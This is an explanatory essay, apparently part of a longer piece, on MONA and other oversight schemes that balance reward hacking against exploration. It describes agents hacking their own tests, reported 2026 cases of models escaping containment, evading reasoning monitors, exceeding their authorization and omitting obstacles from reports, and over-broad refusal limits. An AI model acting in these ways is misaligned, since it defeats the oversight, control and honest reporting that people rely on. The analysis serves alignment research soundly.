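Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for both steps, so the agent learns to write easy tests. With MONA, only the score for the tests affects how the agent learns to write them, so it learns to write varied tests, which score 0.10, instead of easy ones, which score 0.09. Once the tests are varied, the program that always answers "true" passes only half of them. It earns 0.42 for the second step, while the real program earns 0.60, so the agent also learns to write the real program.

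A stricter rater would not have fixed ordinary training in this example. If the rater had given the easy tests a zero, the agent would still have earned 0.92 in total. The developers could instead give the rater's opinion more weight, but because the two scores differ so little, they would have to increase that weight more than thirtyfold.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards. The ordinary agents learned to write simple tests that were correct but didn't cover the problem, and then to write programs that exploited them. In Lindner's example, the test has an empty list as its input and zero as the right answer, and the program always returns zero. These agents earned high rewards but did badly on the held-out tests. The MONA agents earned lower rewards but did much better on those tests.

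Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both groups of agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA kept its agents from learning the hacks but not from exploring them. Lindner also told Filan that MONA seemed to improve exploration in some experiments. The agents found good first steps more easily, and once training had reinforced those steps, they explored more from there. People who worry that oversight prevents useful detours would expect the opposite. The improvement presumably depends on an overseer who can recognize a good first step.

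Filan asked why the MONA agents didn't write easy tests, since these are correct and the simplest to write. Lindner thinks the rater scored more thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions were about correctness. He expects that if the rater had scored only correctness, the agent would have kept its initial habits, because nothing would have pushed it toward easy tests. If so, an overseer can be neutral about an odd step without teaching the agent to hack, as long as the agent doesn't already tend to hack. But the team never tried such a rater, and Lindner conceded that the hack could return if the rewards also favoured simplicity.

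MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In this experiment, the agent could write a program that listed the expected answer to each of its tests. It did so occasionally, and more often with ordinary training. The deduction for length was meant to discourage this.

The starting point was also artificial. Gemini had already trained on so many similar problems that it had little room to improve, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this prompt affected how it explored. Lindner accepts the criticism that nobody would build a real coding agent this way, so we can't tell from the experiment how much such an agent would gain or lose from MONA.

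### Less capable by which measure?

MONA therefore made these agents more capable on the held-out tests, even though they earned less measured reward. In the loan experiment, too, the ordinary agent earned more reward only by doing something the designers had tried to prevent.

We can think of measured reward as the true value of the work plus an error. When a safer method lowers measured reward, either part may have fallen. In the triangle example, MONA lowered measured reward by 0.31 but raised the share of held-out tests passed from 50% to 90%. A developer who saw only the reward would conclude that MONA had made the system worse.

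The error is close to zero in Go and small in math problems with checkable answers, so a lower score there is good evidence of lost capability. For a research plan or a business strategy, the error may be large, and developers usually have no equivalent of the held-out tests. A developer might then mistake an improvement for a loss and reject approval-based training, or accept a real loss because they attribute the lower score to error.

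Customers may have the same difficulty. A program that always answers "true" will fail the first time someone enters a triangle with three different sides, but the faults of a business plan may take years to appear. Until then, the developer whose system scores higher may well win the customers.

### When the trade is worth making

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in January 2025 to improve their monitoring before turning to MONA, which they expected to lower measured reward. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all. Lindner was more hopeful when he spoke to Filan later that year. He thought it "totally plausible" that MONA would help performance in the near term, but he didn't recommend that developers adopt it or claim that it would match the best results of outcome training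 with a well-specified reward.

According to Lindner, developers already use something close to MONA when they train chatbots on people's ratings, because they typically optimize one response at a time. MONA would be a bigger change for agents that work for a day before anyone judges the result. Lindner suggests letting such an agent work for about an hour and then judging whether its approach is good.

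The advice to wait assumed that developers could notice a system's bad behaviour, correct it without ruining the system, and replace the system before it did serious damage. Events in 2026 gave some reason to doubt these assumptions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes how two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this.

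On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI noticed the behaviour and could stop it, but the agent had plenty of time before the run stopped.

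Off-goal actions may also be getting harder to notice. Developers often monitor an agent by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that this model was better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If this continues, the case for MONA will get stronger by Farquhar and colleagues' reasoning.

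### A capable model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, between these two releases, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model went beyond its task without checking with anyone.

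According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Mint describes OpenAI as having to choose between a more persistent model and one that avoided unauthorized behaviour. An agent needs persistence to take detours, but one that has learned to work around every setback may treat a missing permission as another setback to work around.

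A developer earns nothing from customers on a model it can't release, however capable the model is. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The earlier release had been planned for October, so the delay was somewhere between two and a half and seven weeks.

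Suppose a developer normally sells each model for 26 weeks before replacing it. If a model strays from its scope and repairs delay its release by five weeks, it is on sale for only 21 weeks and would have to earn about 24% more per week than a well-behaved model to bring in the same revenue. Many of its off-goal actions would have to prove useful to make it that much more valuable.

The calculation assumes that the developer won't release the model as it is. A rival with a lower standard for release would face no delay. When OpenAI paused some work over safety in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic still insisted it didn't need to slow down, and that the two companies might end up on different release schedules. Off-goal actions are therefore a competitive disadvantage only to the extent that developers, customers or governments refuse to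 accept them. A developer may also benefit from a model's extra ability by using it for its own research without selling it.

The delay doesn't seem to have put OpenAI far behind. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multi-step professional work, at a fraction of the cost. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how GPT-6.1 Astra would have compared. thezvi reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work.

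We can't tell from this case whether approval-based training would have helped. Nobody compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a version trained that way, and its problems may not have come from long-horizon rewards. The case does show that a major developer was willing to delay a more persistent model because of how it behaved.

### Permission and apparent usefulness

OpenAI's objection was that GPT-6.1 Astra did things it had no authorization to do. That is different from objecting that a step looks useless, and an overseer can penalize either without penalizing the other. The lidar agent could take any of these four steps:

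| | Looks useful | Doesn't look useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Comparing the prices of lasers | Reading CD-player manuals |
| **Not permitted** | Breaking into a supplier's computer to copy its prices | Breaking into a museum's computer to look around |

A rule about permission blocks both break-ins and allows the steps involving the manuals and the museum. A progress score penalizes those two harmless steps and may even reward breaking into the supplier's computer, since the prices would help the project. An overseer who scores only progress can therefore suppress harmless exploration and still encourage a serious violation.

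The worry about lost detours concerns permitted work that looks pointless, such as the CD-player manuals. Evidence that agents do damage when they exceed their authority is a good reason to enforce permissions, but not to mark down this kind of work. The overseer of the automated research agents kept to this distinction by checking only whether their code followed the rules.

Enforcing a permission requirement doesn't have to stop other work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer, though it waits for the user on consequential decisions. An agent like this could keep reading manuals while it waited for permission to order parts.

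Permission rules that are too broad can still reduce capability. GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter default limits on cybersecurity requests than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that these limits block some legitimate research and make the new model less useful for permitted security tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also cut off its most capable models' internet access before resuming their training. This makes it harder for a model to break into outside systems, but also prevents any exploration that starts with an online search.

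Measuring how well a model respects permissions is also hard. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint. The two organizations tested different situations, so both results may be right, but a developer who relied on only one could misjudge the model.

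Even carefully enforced permission rules would not have prevented the hack in the coding experiment. The agent had permission to write tests, the easy tests it wrote were all correct, and nobody had forbidden it to write ten that were alike. To stop a hack made of permitted steps, someone has to judge whether each step is useful, or at least keep the later reward from reinforcing those steps.

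## Ways to oversee that leave room for detours

An overseer can judge usefulness without penalizing every step whose use isn't clear yet. Some remedies leave part of the work unscored, and others change what the score measures or how developers use it. Most of them protect detours by giving some weight to later results, which sacrifices some of the safety that MONA gains by ignoring those results.

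### Thinking that nobody scores

In Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, an agent thinks in isolation, and auditors judge only the action it proposes at the end. As Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the agent can still consult a saved copy of the internet. The lidar agent could therefore spend an afternoon reading CD-player manuals, try three ideas that fail and work out whether a fourth lens mount would fit before proposing anything. If the auditors like the proposal, training reinforces all the work behind it, including the dead ends. Within the step, this works like outcome supervision, with the auditors' opinion of the proposal as the outcome.

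The agent loses this freedom when it needs something from the outside world. If someone has to put a lens in a freezer to see whether the mount holds, the agent must propose the test, and an auditor who doesn't see why it is useful will give it a low score. Long thinking may still help, because the agent can do calculations that show why the test is worth running. But the remedy protects detours best in mathematics, programming and design work that the agent can do in a simulator. The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reconsider its work and try alternatives when its reward depended only on the finished response, though a rule rather than an overseer judged that response.

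Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's arrangement keeps training from reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence, because no score given after a real-world action is used to train the steps before it. He worries more about the skills an agent learns from thinking at length. Planning ahead, inventing strategies, noticing what confuses it and predicting how the auditors will react can all improve its proposals, but they would also help it carry out a harmful plan.

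The agent may also come to care about what happens after the audit. Auditors judge a proposal partly by what they expect it to lead to, so an agent with long-term aims will often score well, and training then won't push it to drop those aims. They would become a problem when the agent got the chance to do something irreversible that served them better than a good audit would, because a low score would come too late to prevent it. Byrnes would worry less if developers let the agent think only briefly, but he would also doubt that such an agent could do much.

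### Time allowed for trials

For detours that involve real actions, an overseer could give the agent time for trials and judge what it learns from them. Employers who want new ideas from staff have a similar problem, and economists have studied how to pay for those ideas.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models an agent who works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. A conventional method succeeds with a known probability $p_1$. A new method succeeds with an unknown probability $p_2$, which the agent expects to be lower than $p_1$. One success with the new method would raise that expectation above $p_1$. The agent can repeat the conventional method, or try the new one first and return to the conventional one if it fails. Manso's condition for the trial to be worthwhile simplifies to

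$$\mathbb{E}[p_2] \ge \frac{p_1}{1 + \mathbb{E}[p_2 \mid S] - p_1},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[p_2 \mid S]$ is the expected probability after one success.

Suppose the lidar agent's usual method succeeds half the time. An unfamiliar kind of mount either works 90% of the time or never works, and both are equally likely. The first trial then has a 45% chance of success, so a score for the next step alone favours the usual method. Over two periods, the usual method produces 1.00 success on average. Trying the mount first produces

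$$0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 1.13.$$

Under Manso's condition, the trial would be worthwhile even if its initial chance of success were only 36%, as long as one success still raised that estimate to 90%. Manso notes that the agent should accept a larger early sacrifice if it will work for more periods or if a whole team can use what it finds.

An employer who sees only the results can still learn something about which method the agent tried:

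| Results | Usual method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 40.5% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 4.5% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 27.5% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 27.5% |

In Manso's best contract for encouraging exploration, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, partly because an early success followed by a failure suggests that the agent never tried anything new. Even an agent who fails twice may earn more than one who succeeds and then fails, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Incentives for Innovation* (2008).

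Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this idea in laboratory experiments with 379 people. Participants ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager recommended selling green, sour, expensive lemonade in the business district. The best strategy was to sell sweet, cheap, pink lemonade near the school. Moving to the school matched the old profit only if participants also made large changes to at least two other choices, so most would have to accept lower profits first.

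One group earned a fixed wage, another earned half the profits from all 20 periods, and a third earned half the profits from only the last ten. Two more groups had the same pay as the third, but the experiment would end early for them if their profits in the first ten periods were too low. One of these two groups would receive compensation if it ended early.

| Pay | Reached the best location |
|---|---|
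| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Share of profits from all periods | 40% |
| Share of profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| Last ten periods, with a threat of early termination | 45% |
| Last ten periods, with the threat and compensation | 65% |

The people who earned a share of all profits could have recovered their early losses later, but they mostly adjusted the old recipe. In the first ten periods, they chose a different location only half the time, compared with 80% for those who earned a share of only the later profits. The people on a fixed wage also explored a lot, but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82% of those paid from later profits. A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University has registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, planned to end in April 2026.

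These results apply only partly to trained systems. Ederer and Manso found that risk aversion explained much of the poor performance under ordinary profit sharing, but a standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes average reward and so isn't risk-averse. People also explored on a fixed wage, whereas an agent that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing from it. And a person can read a contract and plan for it at once, while an agent may need many attempts before its rewards change what it does.

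Forgiving early failure also wouldn't give the lidar agent the practice it needs at finishing the detour.

An overseer in MONA could score a trial on its expected value, as with the laser-safety standard. In the new-mount example, the trial would score 1.13 and the usual method 1.00. This keeps MONA's protection because the score doesn't depend on the trial's result, but the overseer again has to estimate the chances well.

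The overseer could instead give the agent five days and then judge what it had learned, including from failures. This would protect detours whose value the overseer couldn't foresee. But it would turn five days of real actions into one large step, and the agent could earn credit for any hack that fits into that time or exaggerate what a pointless trial had taught it. Allowing less time and firmly limiting the permitted actions would reduce these risks, but would rule out slow detours. Ederer and Manso tested people, so their experiment doesn't show how well either arrangement would work with a trained agent.

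### Judgements that steer the search

An overseer's mistakes do less lasting damage if they affect only where an agent explores. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, tested this in a method called HuGE, short for Human Guided Exploration. People look at two situations that a robot has already reached and say which is closer to the goal. From these comparisons, a model learns to estimate the distance $f(s,g)$ between any situation $s$ and the goal $g$. The robot then picks an earlier situation to return to, with probability proportional to

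$$e^{-\alpha f(s,g)},$$

and moves at random from there. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the robot relies on the estimates.

The robot learns its policy separately, without using human judgements, through *hindsight relabelling*. It trains on its recorded journeys, each of which is a correct example of how to reach the place where it ended, even if the robot was trying to go somewhere else. If people send the robot the wrong way, it takes longer to find the goal, but it doesn't learn to treat the wrong way as correct.

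The maze robot has stopped in two places, one a metre from the goal but behind the wall, and the other 6.3 metres from the goal, below the gap. If people judge by straight-line distance and the model's estimates match those figures, the robot chooses to explore from the place below the gap only 0.5% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, and 26% of the time with $\alpha = 0.2$. Once it gets through the gap and reaches the goal, it can learn the whole route, including the part that people thought was taking it away from the goal.

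Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and navigating a maze, using computer-generated comparisons. It eventually did as well as a version that always chose the best place to explore from, and it did better than an agent that used the comparisons as its reward. When 109 non-experts in 13 countries supplied 2,678 comparisons for one of the tasks, set in a kitchen, the robot learned faster than it had with the computer-generated ones. A physical robot that started from five demonstrations learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours.

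When Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to the comparisons, HuGE took longer but still found a solution. They also illustrated a case where the estimates have three peaks and only one is at the goal. An agent that maximizes the estimates can get stuck at a false peak, while HuGE explores from all three and can still learn the way to the real goal. A strong enough bias could still delay the discovery longer than a developer is willing to wait.

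With HuGE, the overseer gives up control over what the agent learns to do. Nobody approves the agent's actions, and it learns how to reach whatever states it happens upon while exploring. In Camera Dropbox, such an agent could learn to put a box in front of the camera because it had once done so by accident. Whether it later used that skill would depend on the goals it received.

The method also requires a goal that the agent can recognize when it reaches it, such as a stack of blocks. Nobody can show the lidar agent the cheaper unit it is supposed to invent. Random movements may be acceptable for a small robot in a laboratory, but a developer wouldn't want an agent to send random emails to suppliers.

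### Scoring the change in the chance of success

A progress score can measure whether a step makes success more likely, rather than how finished the work looks. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) scored each step of a mathematical solution by how much it changed the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. They argue that judging steps by correctness can be a mistake, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

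The chance of success depends on which policy continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a separate policy, the *prover*, and score each step by its advantage, which is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. They train a *process advantage verifier* on many sampled continuations to predict this advantage. The model in training then learns from both the verifier's score and the final result.

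If the prover is the model itself, the extra score adds nothing, because ordinary outcome training already makes the same comparison. A very weak prover fails whatever the step, and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so neither can tell good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues therefore often use a prover that makes $K$ attempts and keeps the best. Suppose a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 20% to 40%:

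| Attempts by the prover | Before the step | After the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | +20.0 points |
| 4 | 59.0% | 87.0% | +28.0 points |
| 32 | 99.9% | 100.0% | +0.1 points |

Several attempts can also reveal the value of a detour that the model rarely completes. The untrained lidar agent follows the odd mount with the necessary second step only 10% of the time and otherwise delivers a unit of quality 4. On average, trying the mount leads to quality 4.6, which is worse than the 7 from the direct route. But suppose a prover makes $K$ attempts from that point and keeps the best unit. The average becomes

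$$4 + 6\,(1 - 0.9^K),$$

which is greater than 7 once $K$ reaches seven. A score based on this prover would favour the mount before the agent had learned to finish the job. With only four attempts it would still favour the direct route. And if none of the prover's attempts ever completes the detour, no number of attempts will reveal its value.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH problems with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Using the scores to choose among partial solutions gave accuracy more than 8% higher than using an outcome scorer to choose among finished ones. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller models, adding the step scores to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7%, and the models needed about a sixth as much training data to match those trained on outcome rewards alone. The smallest model was the best prover for both, so the overseer's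 helper doesn't have to be stronger than the system it helps train.

The models trained with step scores also searched more widely. After outcome training alone, Setlur and colleagues' smallest model did worse with 64 or more attempts than a version that had only learned from example solutions, and Yue and colleagues later found that outcome training can reduce the number of problems a model solves over many attempts. Setlur's model that also received step scores did better than the outcome-trained one at every number of attempts up to 128, and it solved some problems that the version trained on examples hadn't solved in 256 attempts. So step scores can widen a search when they measure the right thing.

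The choice of score matters, though. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem from the rephrased question, so every rephrasing earned a high score.

The safety problem comes from how the verifier learns. Its scores depend on which continuations reached a high final reward, so a hack that makes that reward more likely is scored as progress. In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a set of ten easy tests makes the next program much more likely to pass, so a verifier trained on those rewards would score the easy tests highly. Setlur and colleagues avoided this problem by using mathematics with known answers, but a plan for a cheaper lidar unit can't be checked against a known answer.

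### Going back when the scores are unreliable

Verifiers that learn from sampled continuations make errors, and small errors can add up over a long piece of work. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that writes strings of the letters a, b and c. Every string without a c is equally good. At each step, the model weighs each possible next letter by a score for the string it would produce. The scores are perfect except that they are slightly too high for strings ending in a.

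Suppose a model should choose the letters a and b equally often, but its odds of choosing a are 10% too high. It then chooses a 52.4% of the time. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two extra a's, too few to notice. In a string of 10,000, it adds about 238, while chance alone would usually cause a difference of about 50. The error affects rare strings sooner. Even at 100 letters, a string of all b's is about 130 times rarer than it should be. A long detour made of slightly undervalued steps could become rare in the same way, without any one step getting a very low score.

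A score can also arrive late. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the score for each step reflects only the steps before it, so it can't help the model choose the next step but does show whether the last one was a mistake. Only a model that can go back can use that information, and it may then undo the mistake.

The method, VGB, lets the model erase its latest step. At each point, the model randomly either adds a step or goes back. The weight for adding a particular step is the model's usual probability of that step multiplied by the score of the resulting string. The weight for going back is the score of the current string. If the scores overvalue a string by 10%, the model is more likely to enter it but also more likely to leave it by going back, and the two errors cancel out.

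To see why, let $\pi(y)$ be the model's usual probability of writing a string $y$, and $\hat V(y)$ its score. After multiplying the weights at each point by the probability of the string there, the move into $y$ and the move back out both have weight

$$\pi(y)\,\hat V(y).$$

In the long run, the process therefore visits each finished string in proportion to $\pi(y)\,\hat V(y)$, because no other moves are possible from a finished string. If the final scores are exact, the finished strings appear in the right proportions, even if the scores along the way are wrong.

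This correction takes time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every intermediate score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, the number of moves needed grows roughly as

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4,$$

where $H$ is the length of the finished work. A process that only moves forward needs just $H$ steps. A run of VGB may also stop on an unfinished string, and the developer then has to start it again. If the final scores are inexact, the guarantee is weaker. VGB still makes most good strings reasonably likely, but their proportions may be wrong.

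VGB can therefore need many more moves to find a detour that the overseer badly undervalues. The lidar unit with its housing apart would be worth 10 to an agent that always finishes the job from there, but the overseer rated it 3. That error, a factor of 3.3, multiplies the guaranteed number of moves by more than 120. If the overseer rated the unfinished unit 0, VGB would never enter that state, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

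Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks. When a language model had to complete strings of brackets, VGB combined accuracy and variety better than the comparison methods. When a model wrote test cases for a short Python function, VGB came closer to the right mix of lengths but did about the same on two other measures. It usually needed more computation. The practical version stopped at the first finished string, which can bias the results.

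Like selection, VGB doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't train the model out of taking detours, but it also can't teach the model a detour it would never propose. It can still favour a hack if the final score rewards one. Going back is also easy only in text or a simulator, since an agent that has emailed a supplier can't unsend the email.

### Scoring what looks interesting

An overseer could also ask whether a step looks interesting, even if it doesn't seem to bring the goal closer. Unlike novelty search, a person or language model could tell which new things are likely to matter, and so prefer CD player manuals to coffee machine manuals.

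But interest can be a deceptive objective too. An agent trained on it would learn to propose steps that sound surprising, whether or not they teach it anything. The judge may also miss discoveries that don't resemble what people have found interesting before. It might have dismissed AlphaGo's Move 37 as a bad move, for example.

Using both scores may work better than replacing one with the other, because they can be wrong about different steps. Suppose each score is low for half of all useful detours and high for 20% of pointless steps, and their errors are independent. An overseer who approves a step if either score is high would reject only 25% of useful detours but would approve 36% of pointless steps. If both judges learned from the same text, their errors would overlap and the gain would be smaller.

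The closest test is the novelty requirement that Chen and colleagues set for their research agents, but those agents could see whether each method had worked. An interest score given before any result would lack that correction and could also favour an interesting hack.

### The remedies compared

The main difference between these remedies is whether a detour has to convince anyone before it pays off:

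| Remedy | What is scored | Detours that survive | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored thinking | The action proposed at the end | Those in thought or simulation | Indirect, from language models trained on finished responses | Long thinking teaches hidden planning and ways to please auditors |
| Trials approved in advance | The expected value of what a trial may teach | Those the overseer thinks may teach something | A two-period economic model | The overseer misjudges the chances |
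| Trials judged afterwards | What the agent learned | Those that teach something within the time allowed | Laboratory experiments with people | Hacks that fit into the allowance, and exaggerated reports |
| Human-guided exploration | Which earlier situation is closer to the goal | Those the agent eventually tries, if it can recognize the goal | Simulated tasks and a physical robot | The agent learns from actions that nobody approved |
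| Change in the chance of success | How much a step helps a separate prover | Those the prover can sometimes complete | Mathematics problems with known answers | Hacks count as progress if the final reward is flawed |
| Backtracking | Partial and finished work | Those the model already proposes and the scores don't undervalue too badly | Proofs and small language tasks | High computing costs, flawed final scores and actions that can't be undone |
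| Interest scores | How promising or surprising a step seems | Those that appeal to the judge | Indirect, from a novelty requirement for research agents | Steps that only sound interesting |
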